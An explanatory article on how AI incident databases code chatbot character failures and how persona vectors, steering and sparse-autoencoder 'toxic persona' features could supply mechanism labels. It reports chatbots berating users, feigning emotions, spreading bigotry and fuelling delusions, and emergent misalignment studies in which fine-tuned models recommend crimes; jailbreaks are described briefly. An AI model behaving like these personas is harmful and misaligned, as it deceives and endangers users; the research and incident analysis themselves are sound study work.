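# Using laboratory persona measurements to label the causes of chatbot character incidents

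## What incident records say about chatbot character failures

The AI Incident Database is a public, nonprofit catalogue of events in which an AI system harmed somebody or nearly did. It began in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 events when *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) used it to study how harm comes about. Its editors work mostly from press reports. Some entries are character incidents, in which a chatbot's manner, claimed identity or apparent values depart from its intended character and somebody alleges harm or near-harm. For example, a chatbot may turn hostile or start hinting at secrets of the universe.

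An incident coder, which can be a person or a program, assigns standard categories to each entry so that others can search and count the entries. For character incidents, these categories mostly describe what the chatbot wrote and what harm followed. Since 2025, researchers have also found that changes in a chatbot's character go along with measurable patterns inside the language model that runs it. Whether a coder could use those patterns to classify incidents depends first on what the entries contain.

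### The Bing Chat entry

Microsoft opened a chat version of its Bing search engine to early testers in February 2023. Several of them soon published conversations in which it berated them or said it could feel and think. The AI Incident Database covers these conversations in *Incident 477*, titled "Bing Chat Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users". The entry is dated 14 February 2023 and lists five news stories and one Microsoft blog post. According to its one-sentence description, early testers reported that Bing Chat, in extended conversations, had "tendencies to make up facts and emulate emotions through an unintended persona".

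Most of that sentence describes outputs. Anyone with the transcripts can check whether Bing Chat made up facts and wrote as if it had emotions. The sentence also says that the trouble arose in extended conversations, which hints at what set it off. In the last phrase, "unintended" refers to Microsoft's plans for the product, while "through" implies that the false facts and emotional language came from the persona. Nobody had examined the inside of the model, and the journalists had only transcripts, so the phrase summarises how the conversations struck the people who read them.

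Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* attributed the chatbot's problems to sessions of 15 or more questions and gave two explanations. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. A later Microsoft post, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, is the one attached to incident 477. It repeated the explanation about long sessions and announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. A coder who read only that post would miss the explanation about tone. One who found both explanations in GeekWire, a technology news site, would still have only Microsoft as a source, because GeekWire was quoting Microsoft.

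As of 2024, the entry's only codes came from a single scheme, and a program had assigned them. They place the event under "Overreliance and unsafe use", which the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines by what users do (treating AI systems as human, trusting them, depending on them). That may well describe some of the people who talked to Bing Chat, but it leaves out the chatbot's manner, which made the event news.

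### Codes for harm and codes for cause

The database hosts several classification schemes, or taxonomies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two families, one for recording what harm an incident did and one for recording why it happened.

The main harm taxonomy comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Under the definition in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an event counts as AI harm only if an entity experienced a harm event or harm issue and that harm is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. CSET's coders also separate tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly. Many character incidents involve intangible harm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents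 from the AI Incident Database* that in such cases it is hard to know whether harm occurred or only could have.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's domain taxonomy is another harm scheme, with seven broad domains and, in the database's version, 23 subdomains. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds a severity scale with 13 categories of harm. Ten come from CSET's work, and the other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. Psychological and epistemic harm suit character incidents well, but they still concern what happened to the user.

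The MIT repository's causal taxonomy covers less about causes than its name suggests. Its three fields record which entity caused the risk (AI, human or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Of the 988 incidents with a timing code, 958 are coded "post-deployment".

Two more chatbot incidents make the weakness plain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* concerns Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 642* concerns a day in February 2024 when ChatGPT began returning nonsense, because of what the entry describes as a language processing bug. Here they are beside Bing Chat:

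| Incident | What the chatbot produced | MIT domain code | MIT causal codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: Tay, 2016 | Racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets | Exposure to toxic content | AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
| 477: Bing Chat, 2023 | Invented facts and emotional language | Overreliance and unsafe use | AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
| 642: ChatGPT, 2024 | Nonsense | Lack of capability or robustness | AI, unintentional, post-deployment |

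The harm codes tell the three events apart and the causal codes do not.

CSET's first taxonomy also had a field for causes. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists its options as specification (the system's behaviour did not match its designer's intentions), robustness (the system became unsafe because of its surroundings or inputs) and assurance (nobody could adequately monitor or control the system). CSET's coders gave Tay all three, which is defensible but doesn't help a later reader understand what went wrong.

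Sidhu and colleagues point out that no taxonomy covers the whole database. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since stopped.

### How a coder uses GMF

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is the most serious attempt in the database to record technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed it for coders who have only public reports, as described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. They assumed outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident, so they built the procedure around informed guessing.

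The coder first labels the system's goal, which the reports nearly always reveal. Bing Chat's would be "Chatbot". The coder then finds earlier incidents with the same goal and uses the methods in those systems, along with specialist knowledge, to label the methods in the new case. Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing* (April 2023), a document on responsible AI, names OpenAI's GPT-4 as one of the technologies behind the product. GPT-4 is a type of neural network called a transformer, so "Transformer" is a safe label. The coder then searches for incidents with the same method and infers the technical failure causes from all of this information.

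The coder supports each label with a snippet from the reports, a comment explaining the choice, and a modifier. "Known" means the label almost certainly applies, and "potential" means it probably does. For Bing Chat, a coder who labeled session length as a cause could attach Microsoft's statement that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". The modifier should be "potential", because Microsoft presented its explanations as beliefs and published no test of them.

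Pittaras and McGregor first tried the scheme on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Their coders assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical failure causes per incident, and marked 48.68% of all labels "known". That percentage overstates how often causes were known, because goals are nearly always known. If every goal label in the trial was known, those averages imply that only about 39% of the method and cause labels combined were known.

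By 2024 GMF covered 188 incidents, according to Paeth and colleagues. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows the failure causes that coders have used most:

| Marked "known" | Incidents | Marked "potential" | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
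| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

None of these labels describes a change of character. "Generalization Failure" comes closest. It means that a model behaves well in conditions like those of its training but badly outside them, and Bing Chat's long sessions might be an example. But the label would also fit a self-driving car that misreads an unfamiliar road sign, so readers learn very little from it about Bing Chat in particular. "Misinformation Generation Hazard" suits the invented facts, but it describes the output more than the reason for it. Coders marked "Generalization Failure" as known in 68 incidents and as only potential in 24, which shows a lot of confidence given that the scheme relies largely on news stories.

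The gap exists because coders developed the vocabulary on systems that misclassify things. The GMF page lists 37 incidents with autonomous driving as the known goal, 24 with face recognition and 18 with chatbots, and the most common known technology is visual object detection. The retrieval step may preserve the gap, because a coder who looks up earlier chatbot incidents finds the labels that earlier coders had available. The design still allows new labels, because Pittaras and McGregor left the set of tags open so that it could change with the field.

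One chatbot with a marked character does have GMF codes. Luda, which the Korean start-up Scatter Lab gave the character of a 20-year-old student, made bigoted remarks about lesbians, Black people and people with disabilities in late 2020. A test copy of the AI Incident Database site lists six known technical failures for Luda under *Incident 106*: adversarial data, distributional bias, unauthorized data, inadequate anonymization, inappropriate training content, and unsafe exposure or access. These codes are useful, but nearly all of them concern the data that went into Luda or what the company did with it. They don't cover how that data produced a bigoted character inside the model.

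### Output, mechanism and upstream cause

Because that step is missing, we need separate terms. An output description categorizes what the system produced without giving a reason for it. A mechanism label categorizes the process inside the system that produced the output. An upstream cause is the change or input that put the model into its internal state: a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a reward signal in training, the training data, or a conversation.

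In incident 477, "made-up facts" and "emulated emotions" describe the chatbot's output. The extended conversations may be an upstream cause, as may the hostile or needling tone of some testers, if Microsoft was right that the chatbot mirrored users' tone. "Unintended persona" is worded as a mechanism, but the evidence supports it only as a description of output. In Luda's case, the inappropriate training content is an upstream cause.

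Hoffmann uses the word "mechanism" more broadly, for six pathways from deployment to harm, such as misuse, attacks on AI systems, failures of human oversight and AI failures. All three incidents in the table above could count as AI failures under her scheme, though Tay might also count as misuse or an attack because of what its users did. Her pathways help policymakers who want to know which actor to regulate. A mechanism label in the narrower sense would subdivide the AI failures and would not apply to a large part of the database. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and traced most of them to problems in how people used the systems.

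For character incidents, though, such a label could help the database's editors apply an existing rule. They file an incident as a "variant" of an earlier one if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. When they don't know the causes, they can only guess whether they match.

A label for the cause could bring together events that look different on the surface. According to The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), people wrote to OpenAI's leaders in the spring of 2025 to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and shed light on mysteries of the universe. The database links that story to one entry about a teenager's suicide and another about mental health crises. It does not link the story to Bing Chat's insults of 2023, and judging by outputs and harms alone, it shouldn't. But if both chatbots slipped out of their assistant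 character in the same way, it would make sense to group the two events when trying to prevent a third. That they did is a conjecture, and a coder would need evidence from inside both models to test it.

The opposite mistake, treating a software fault as a character failure, is easier to document. A 2023 Washington Post headline described Bing Chat as "going off the rails", and a 2024 VentureBeat headline used the same expression for ChatGPT's gibberish, which came from a software fault that OpenAI found and fixed. In August 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also sent users gibberish, which xAI attributed to a temporary bug, according to *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A chatbot that produces gibberish has not necessarily taken on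 another character, but a coder who works from headlines could easily file the two kinds of event together. The database's automatic tool, which matches incidents by wording, is no more reliable. For incident 642, it suggests Tay as a similar case, along with a 2015 incident in which software labelled images of Black people as gorillas.

Knowing the cause of a failure helps developers choose a fix. Hoffmann argues that different routes to harm need different remedies, and the same holds within a single chatbot. Microsoft's limit of five turns makes sense if long sessions confuse the model, but if the model is taking on the user's tone, a user can still be abusive for five turns. The second explanation is still plausible. The OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026) summarises work at Lancaster University in which ChatGPT mirrored sustained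 hostility and sometimes escalated to explicit threats. A developer who knew the internal process might train the model to keep its usual tone when provoked, or watch for the change during the conversation.

### What researchers measure inside a model

A mechanism label requires evidence from inside the model, which takes a little background to understand. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which contains the voices of many real and fictional people. In post-training, the developer then trains the model on sample conversations and rewards preferred answers, so that by default it answers as one character, the helpful assistant. The model can still produce the other voices. A persona, in this technical sense, is a character with consistent traits that the model can represent and speak as, and the assistant is one of many.

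The model is a stack of layers. As it processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. In a large model, the list for a single layer contains thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an illustration.

Suppose a researcher has a model write many polite replies and many hostile ones, then averages the activations at one layer for each set. The polite average is (1, 3, 1) and the hostile average is (4, 3, 5). Subtracting the polite average from the hostile one gives (3, 0, 4), which points from politeness towards hostility in the space of possible activations. Its length is 5, the square root of 9 + 16, so the researcher divides by 5 to get (0.6, 0, 0.8), a direction of length one.

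A projection is how far a set of activations lies along that direction. To find it, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. The polite average has a projection of 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the hostile average has one of 6.4. If the model then produces a reply with activations of (5, 2, 5), its projection is 7.0, a little beyond the hostile average. Someone who had only that number would have some reason to expect a hostile reply.

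The projection alone doesn't show whether the direction helps produce the hostility or only occurs alongside it. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model is writing. Subtracting (3, 0, 4) from (5, 2, 5) leaves (2, 2, 1), which has a projection of 2.0, close to the polite average. If the model then writes politely and still makes sense, that is evidence that activity along this direction helps produce hostile replies. Persona vectors, the toxic persona feature and the Assistant Axis are all directions of this kind, though researchers found them in different ways.

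## Persona vectors: what a reading for a named trait tells a coder

A persona vector is a direction for one trait that researchers have named and described in words, such as "evil" or "sycophantic" (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and other groups have since extended it to dozens of traits. If a chatbot insulted its users while its reading for "impolite" was high, it would be premature for a coder to enter "impolite persona" as the cause, even though the method seems to suit incident coding, which also uses named categories. The reasons start with how researchers build these vectors.

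### How researchers make a persona vector

As Feng, Zhao and colleagues describe in *PERSONA* (2026), the researcher first gives a strong language model a short description of the trait. That model writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for the trait and the other suppressing it, and 40 questions that should bring the trait out. For "consistent", meaning a preference for routine, one prompt calls for conventional approaches and the other for unconventional ones, and one of the questions is about organising the workflow of a team project. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researcher keeps the other half to test the finished vector.

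Some responses don't follow their prompts, so a judge, usually another language model, scores each one from 0 to 100 for the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) kept a pair of responses only if the first scored at least 50 and the second scored below 50. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also discarded incoherent text.

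For each response that passes, the researcher records the activations at one layer and averages them over the whole response. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' averages, as in the earlier example of polite and hostile replies:

v = (1/n⁺) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n⁻) Σ h(x⁻)

Here h(x) stands for the averaged activations of response x, and n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of responses with and without the trait.

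Suppose a layer had only two activations, and four responses passed the filter. The two sycophantic responses have activations of (7, 4) and (5, 6), which average (6, 5). The other two have (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The persona vector for sycophancy is then (6, 5) − (2, 2) = (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, (0.8, 0.6). The projection onto that direction is 7.8 for the sycophantic average and 2.8 for the other.

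Suppose the chatbot in an incident wrote a reply with activations of (5, 3). Its projection is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8, which is 60% of the way from the ordinary average to the sycophantic one. Sun and Zhang don't shrink the vector to length one, so their formula would give 29 for the same reply. A coder therefore can't interpret a raw score without a baseline from the same model and formula.

A reply with activations of (2, 7) would also score 5.8, even though it lies 5 units away from the first reply, as far as the sycophantic average lies from the ordinary one. The two replies get the same score because a projection keeps only the position along one line.

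### Monitoring, fine-tuning and steering

Researchers use persona vectors to track a trait during a conversation, to detect changes after training, and to steer the model. Each use would give a coder a different kind of evidence.

Monitoring depends mainly on whether readings respond to what is happening in the conversation. Sun and Zhang tested this with a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model whose internal numbers, or weights, anyone can download. They had the model play six economic games with instructions to be generous, instructions to be selfish, or neither. Instructions to be generous raised the readings. Instructions to be selfish gave about the same readings as no instructions, either because the model was self-interested by default or because selfishness lies along some other direction. So a low reading for a trait isn't good evidence that the opposite trait is present.

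A coder with the transcript and the model could replay an incident and see at which turn a reading rose. For Bing Chat, this might have helped to separate Microsoft's two explanations. A steady climb in an "impolite" reading over many questions would fit the explanation about long sessions, and a jump after a hostile message would fit the one about tone. The coder should take the readings from the chatbot's turns. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports a small experiment with the Assistant Axis, a related direction, in which a model's own replies were held close to its assistant character. The readings during the user's turns hardly changed, which suggests that those readings describe the user.

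Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to adapt a model to a product. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests whether the "evil" vector can flag models that become broadly harmful during fine-tuning. Two statistical detectors that used only this vector raised false alarms in 8.4% of safe cases and missed 14.7% and 16.6% of dangerous ones. A monitor that used seven traits balanced false alarms and missed cases better. If a tenth of the models a company checks are dangerous, the better of the two single-vector detectors would catch about 8.5 dangerous models in every 100 checked and wrongly flag about 7.6 safe ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

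The result of a before-and-after comparison also depends on whether researchers feed the fine-tuned model's responses back into the original model or into the fine-tuned model itself. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports both measurements for one fine-tuned model on the Assistant Axis. The shift was about 0.06 standard deviations when measured in the original model and about 0.63 when measured in the fine-tuned one. A coder given only one of these numbers could misjudge how much had changed.

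Researchers can also take readings from training data, which would be an upstream cause. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two sets of training text that plant the same seven false facts in a model. A language model wrote one set under instructions to assert each falsehood and never qualify it, and this was the set suspected of making models misbehave. Of eight trait directions, only sycophancy separated the two sets on every fact. "Evil" and "callousness" were each higher in the other set for three facts. Even the sycophancy result is hard to interpret, because text written under orders to assert something is already compliant, regardless of its later effect on a model.

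Steering gives the most dramatic results. Feng and colleagues raised a "nervous" score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100 by adding the vector for that trait. In Sun and Zhang's version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of $100 to give away, the model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered strongly towards altruism. Such a test shows a coder that activity along a direction can change that model's behaviour, but not whether anything similar happened during the incident.

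Sun and Zhang also found that steering can shift a model's words and actions in opposite directions. When they steered the model towards forgiveness in a game about trusting a partner who had cheated before, the judge rated its replies as more forgiving, but the model sent the partner less money. Coders of character incidents mostly work from what the chatbot wrote, so a reading that matches its tone may be little help in predicting what it would do.

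### Whether the reading belongs to the trait in its name

Feng and colleagues checked what else changed when they steered Qwen2.5-7B towards "nervous". The nervousness score rose by 83.8 points, and the carelessness score rose by 15.4, from 2.8 to 18.2. They describe this side effect as small and predictable, which is fair if the aim is to control a chatbot's personality.

The overlap is a bigger problem for a coder who takes readings than those scores suggest. The "nervous" and "careless" vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.601, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite directions. If a model's activations move 10 units along the "nervous" direction, their projection on the "careless" direction therefore rises by about 6. The behavioural side effect was 18% of the main effect, but the side effect on the reading would be 60%. A coder with only the "careless"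 reading could easily blame carelessness for a reply that was mainly nervous.

Other pairs overlap even more. "Calm" and "dependable" have a similarity of 0.751, which Feng and colleagues attribute to stereotypes in the text that models learn from. Some pairs overlap less. When they held "outgoing" steady and varied "compassionate", the score for extraversion moved by no more than 1.2 points. Coders can account for overlap by reporting readings for neighbouring traits along with the one that interests them.

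Some vectors also match their names poorly. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* tests whether the sycophancy direction separates advice built around disagreement with the user from advice with no disagreement. Given one response of each kind, the direction would rank them correctly 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A trait vector may also cover less than its name suggests. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the responses behind their "evil" vectors into four kinds proposed by the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm for pleasure, harm in the name of an ideal, and attacks on people who threaten one's ego. The last two kinds were rare, partly because of the researchers' prompts. Bing Chat's hostility towards testers who provoked it looks most like the fourth kind, so an "evil" vector built from the other kinds might fail to detect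 it.

### Whether steering identifies a mechanism

A successful steering test is some evidence that a direction helps produce its trait, and comparisons with other directions can strengthen that evidence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that random and shuffled directions had almost no effect in their models, so the trait vectors' effects depended on their particular directions.

Quite different directions can have much the same effect. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) gave two models philosophy questions in which the user stated an opinion, and measured how strongly the models favoured the answer that agreed with it. They first reduced this preference with a vector made specifically for sycophancy, then tried ready-made vectors for the roles of sceptic, judge and devil's advocate. On average, the role vectors achieved 68% of the sycophancy vector's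 effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Yet they were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value.

The targeted vector in this comparison came from an older method that uses labelled answers to two-option questions, so the study doesn't directly show that role vectors would rival a persona vector from the 2025 procedure. In Qwen, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy on average, and the role vectors did better by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations, so some of the effect may have come simply from disturbing the model. Both points count against inferring a mechanism from a successful steering test.

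*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. A small push v to the activations changes the model's output scores by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that records how sensitive each score is to each activation. If the later layers ignore some other change v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Because v₀ can have any length, infinitely many vectors steer equally well, and no test of the model's behaviour can pick out one as the real direction for the trait. The proof covers small pushes and assumes that the later layers ignore some changes, a condition Venkatesh and Kurapath consider typical of large models.

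If the later layers in the two-number example respond only to changes in the first number, adding (4, 3) or (4, −3) has the same effect on what the model writes. A coder therefore can't use steering to decide which vector gives the right reading, even when the two readings differ widely. The reply at (2, 7) scores 5.8 on the first vector, much of the way to the sycophantic average. On the second vector, scaled to length one, it scores −2.6, which is below even the non-sycophantic average of 0.4.

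Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on five traits in two models. Vectors from two extraction methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 but produced similar behaviour. In the most striking case, two vectors for positive sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B pointed in largely opposite directions, but the resulting outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The experiments are weaker evidence than the proof, because two vectors that both do very little will also produce similar outputs.

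Steering can also fail where a reading works. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They used the scores to find a direction in the model's activations for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. When used as probes to read activations, the directions cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait. When used for steering, the best of them shifted the model's choices of statements to describe itself but had little visible effect on its open-ended answers. Steering had no observable effect on those choices when the prompt already described a character.

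That last result matters for companion chatbots, whose developers often set a character in the system prompt. A direction could accurately measure such a chatbot's character even if intervening on that direction did little to change it.

A vector that works on average may still fail in a particular conversation. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about assistant behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that steering succeeded on some of these sets and not on others. Steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples used to build a vector pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the trait lay well apart along the vector. Braun suspects that a straight line is often too simple to represent the behaviour. Average success isn't enough for a coder, who works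 on single incidents, but Braun's two measures would be a sensible quality check for any vector that a laboratory offers as evidence.

### The same trait in different models

A coding category needs to mean the same thing across chatbots. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on this, from an audit of 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The paper calls a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly without steering, "steerable" if it was weak at first but steering raised it, and "intractable" if steering barely raised it or the usual procedure could not produce a usable vector.

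| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Results agree closely across models for behaviour that developers train for, such as empathy in a clinical conversation or persistence with a task. They differ most for generic traits such as "angry", "impolite", "sycophantic" and "evil", which are the most relevant to character incidents. The labels are also coarse, since up to 10 traits per model changed category when Zeng and colleagues changed the amount of improvement that counted as steerable.

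Models can differ in whether they yield a vector for "evil". The original procedure produced none for gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the examples when its system prompt contained the word "evil". Zeng and colleagues then used a public variant of the model, fine-tuned to put finishing a task ahead of honesty and consent, which did write the examples. When they added the variant's vector to the original model, the original model's average score for evil reached 61.6 out of 100 at the most effective setting.

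The standard deviation was 44.4, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most responses must have scored near one end of the scale or the other. Zeng and colleagues found that some of the model's reasoning started towards harmful content and then turned back to its safety policy. The same push along that direction could therefore end in a harmful reply or a refusal. A high "evil" reading during an incident wouldn't explain why the user received one rather than the other.

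Zeng and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour and did not compare their vectors with random ones. They also used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, so it scored its own responses. Still, their audit gives coders good reason not to apply one model's threshold to another. Steering usually worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by steering towards the vectors for "scientist" and "contrarian", and in Qwen by steering away from them.

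Vectors transfer better between versions of one model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors after 0.22% of the initial training of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and those early vectors still steered the finished assistant. This helps investigators who have a closely related version of the model involved in an incident. But because the vectors can exist long before an assistant goes wrong, finding one doesn't show that a recent update created the trait.

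### What a coder could write down

A coder with suitable access could record an elevated reading for a trait, such as "the projection on this model's 'impolite' direction was above its normal range in replies 16 to 20". For others to use the entry, it would need to include the model version, the layer, the baseline, the model used to take the reading, and the results for neighbouring traits. Two coders with the same vector and transcript should then get the same number. There is no similar assurance that two coders would both choose the label "unintended persona" for the Bing Chat entry.

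The coder could not then write that impoliteness caused the insults, because the usual reading is an average over the reply itself. It will tend to be high whenever the reply is rude, whatever made it rude. Researchers also take readings from training text that the model didn't write. In that respect, a persona reading is closer to an output description than to a mechanism label, although it comes from inside the model.

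A reading from the end of the prompt is better evidence because the chatbot hasn't written anything yet. Frising and Balcells recorded activations both then and during the reply. But if a user has spent an hour trading insults with a chatbot, even the early reading may only reflect the tone of the conversation so far. To support a causal claim, an investigator would have to replay the incident with the direction removed and show that the chatbot's insults stop, and that removing other directions to the same extent doesn't stop them.

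## The toxic persona feature: what it shows about models changed by training

A researcher must name a trait before building a persona vector. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI started instead from copies of the company's GPT-4o model whose character had changed for the worse during further training. They searched the models' activations for what had changed along with the character, and found a direction that they named the "toxic persona". They selected this direction for its effect on behaviour, so there is more reason to call it a mechanism than there is to call a trait reading one, though only in models that training has altered.

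### Emergent misalignment

The search followed a discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose sample answers contained security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked about other things. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

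Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training data other than insecure code can produce the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They measured misalignment as the share of the model's answers, across 44 test prompts, that showed an intention to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

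The effect also appeared without examples of bad advice. The researchers trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by giving it higher scores for wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a page of bad advice, so the model could hardly have copied a malicious tone from it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on a representation already present in the model. In its reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

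### Searching 2.1 million directions

The tool for the search was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, each d is a direction, and each a is the amount of that direction present. OpenAI's SAE had 2.1 million directions, called latents or features, but at most 64 could have nonzero amounts for any one word or word fragment. Researchers work out what a latent represents after the SAE is trained, by reading the texts in which it is most active, rather than choosing its meaning in advance.

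Wang and colleagues trained the SAE on GPT-4o as it was before post-training, then used it to compare the finished chatbot before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They call this approach model diffing. It has four steps:

1. Run the 44 test prompts through both versions and average each latent's activation. If a latent averages 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, its change is 0.5.
2. Rank the latents by their average increase over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000. A latent's number is its place in this ranking.
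3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000. Take the 40 that cause the most misalignment, adjust the strength of each so that no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten with the strongest effect.
4. Read the texts that activate those ten most strongly, and describe what the texts have in common.

Subtracting the ten latents from misaligned models also made those models behave better. Latent #10 had the strongest effect. Nine other latents had increased more, but none of them were among the final ten. A coder who compared activations before and after an update and blamed the latent that had changed most would have picked the wrong one.

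### Why latent #10 looks like a character

A latent that causes harmful answers might simply represent a harmful topic, such as violence. Some of the evidence fits that reading, because latent #10's direction aligns most closely with words about killing, attacks and executions.

Most of the evidence, though, suggests that latent #10 represents a kind of speaker. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as wartime pilots joking about the buildings they had attacked. In chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character without scruples, while others ask for harmful material under a pretext such as historical research. In pairs with one jailbreak of each kind, the latent's peak activation is higher on the one with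 the character 93% of the time. A latent for a harmful topic should have separated the two kinds much less well. GPT-4o also answered like a comically evil character when the researchers steered it with latent #10.

Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm. Latent #89 is most active on long passages of mock advice, #31 on reports of someone's sarcastic remarks, and #55 on sarcastic lines from fictional characters. In chats, all three are most active when a user tells the model to be sarcastic, so Wang and colleagues call them sarcastic persona latents. Their directions overlap much more than those of random latents, but they are not duplicates.

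These latents suggest how narrow training could have broad effects. A model can get better at producing bad advice by becoming more like a character who would give it, and such characters have other bad habits. The researchers tested part of this idea by adding latent #10 to the original GPT-4o without further training. The model became better at predicting text from the bad-advice datasets and worse at predicting text from almost all the good-advice datasets. Training on bad advice would therefore directly reward an increase in latent #10.

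### What the readings could tell a coder

The average activation of latent #10 over the 44 prompts separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one. The researchers had chosen the latent partly because its activation rose in nine of those misaligned models, so this was an easier test than one on new models would be.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people, such as ordinary Python code. Some of the resulting models became slightly incoherent, and the automatic grader marked some of their answers as misaligned. One answer recommended urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbour. Latent #10 was not very active in these models, so it might help a coder labelling incidents tell a chatbot with a bad character from one that is malfunctioning, a distinction missing from headlines about ChatGPT's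 gibberish in 2024.

The reading can also rise before behaviour changes. In training sets of 6,000 examples, latent #10 was substantially more active once 5% of the examples were bad. Misaligned answers appeared only once the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for insecure code.

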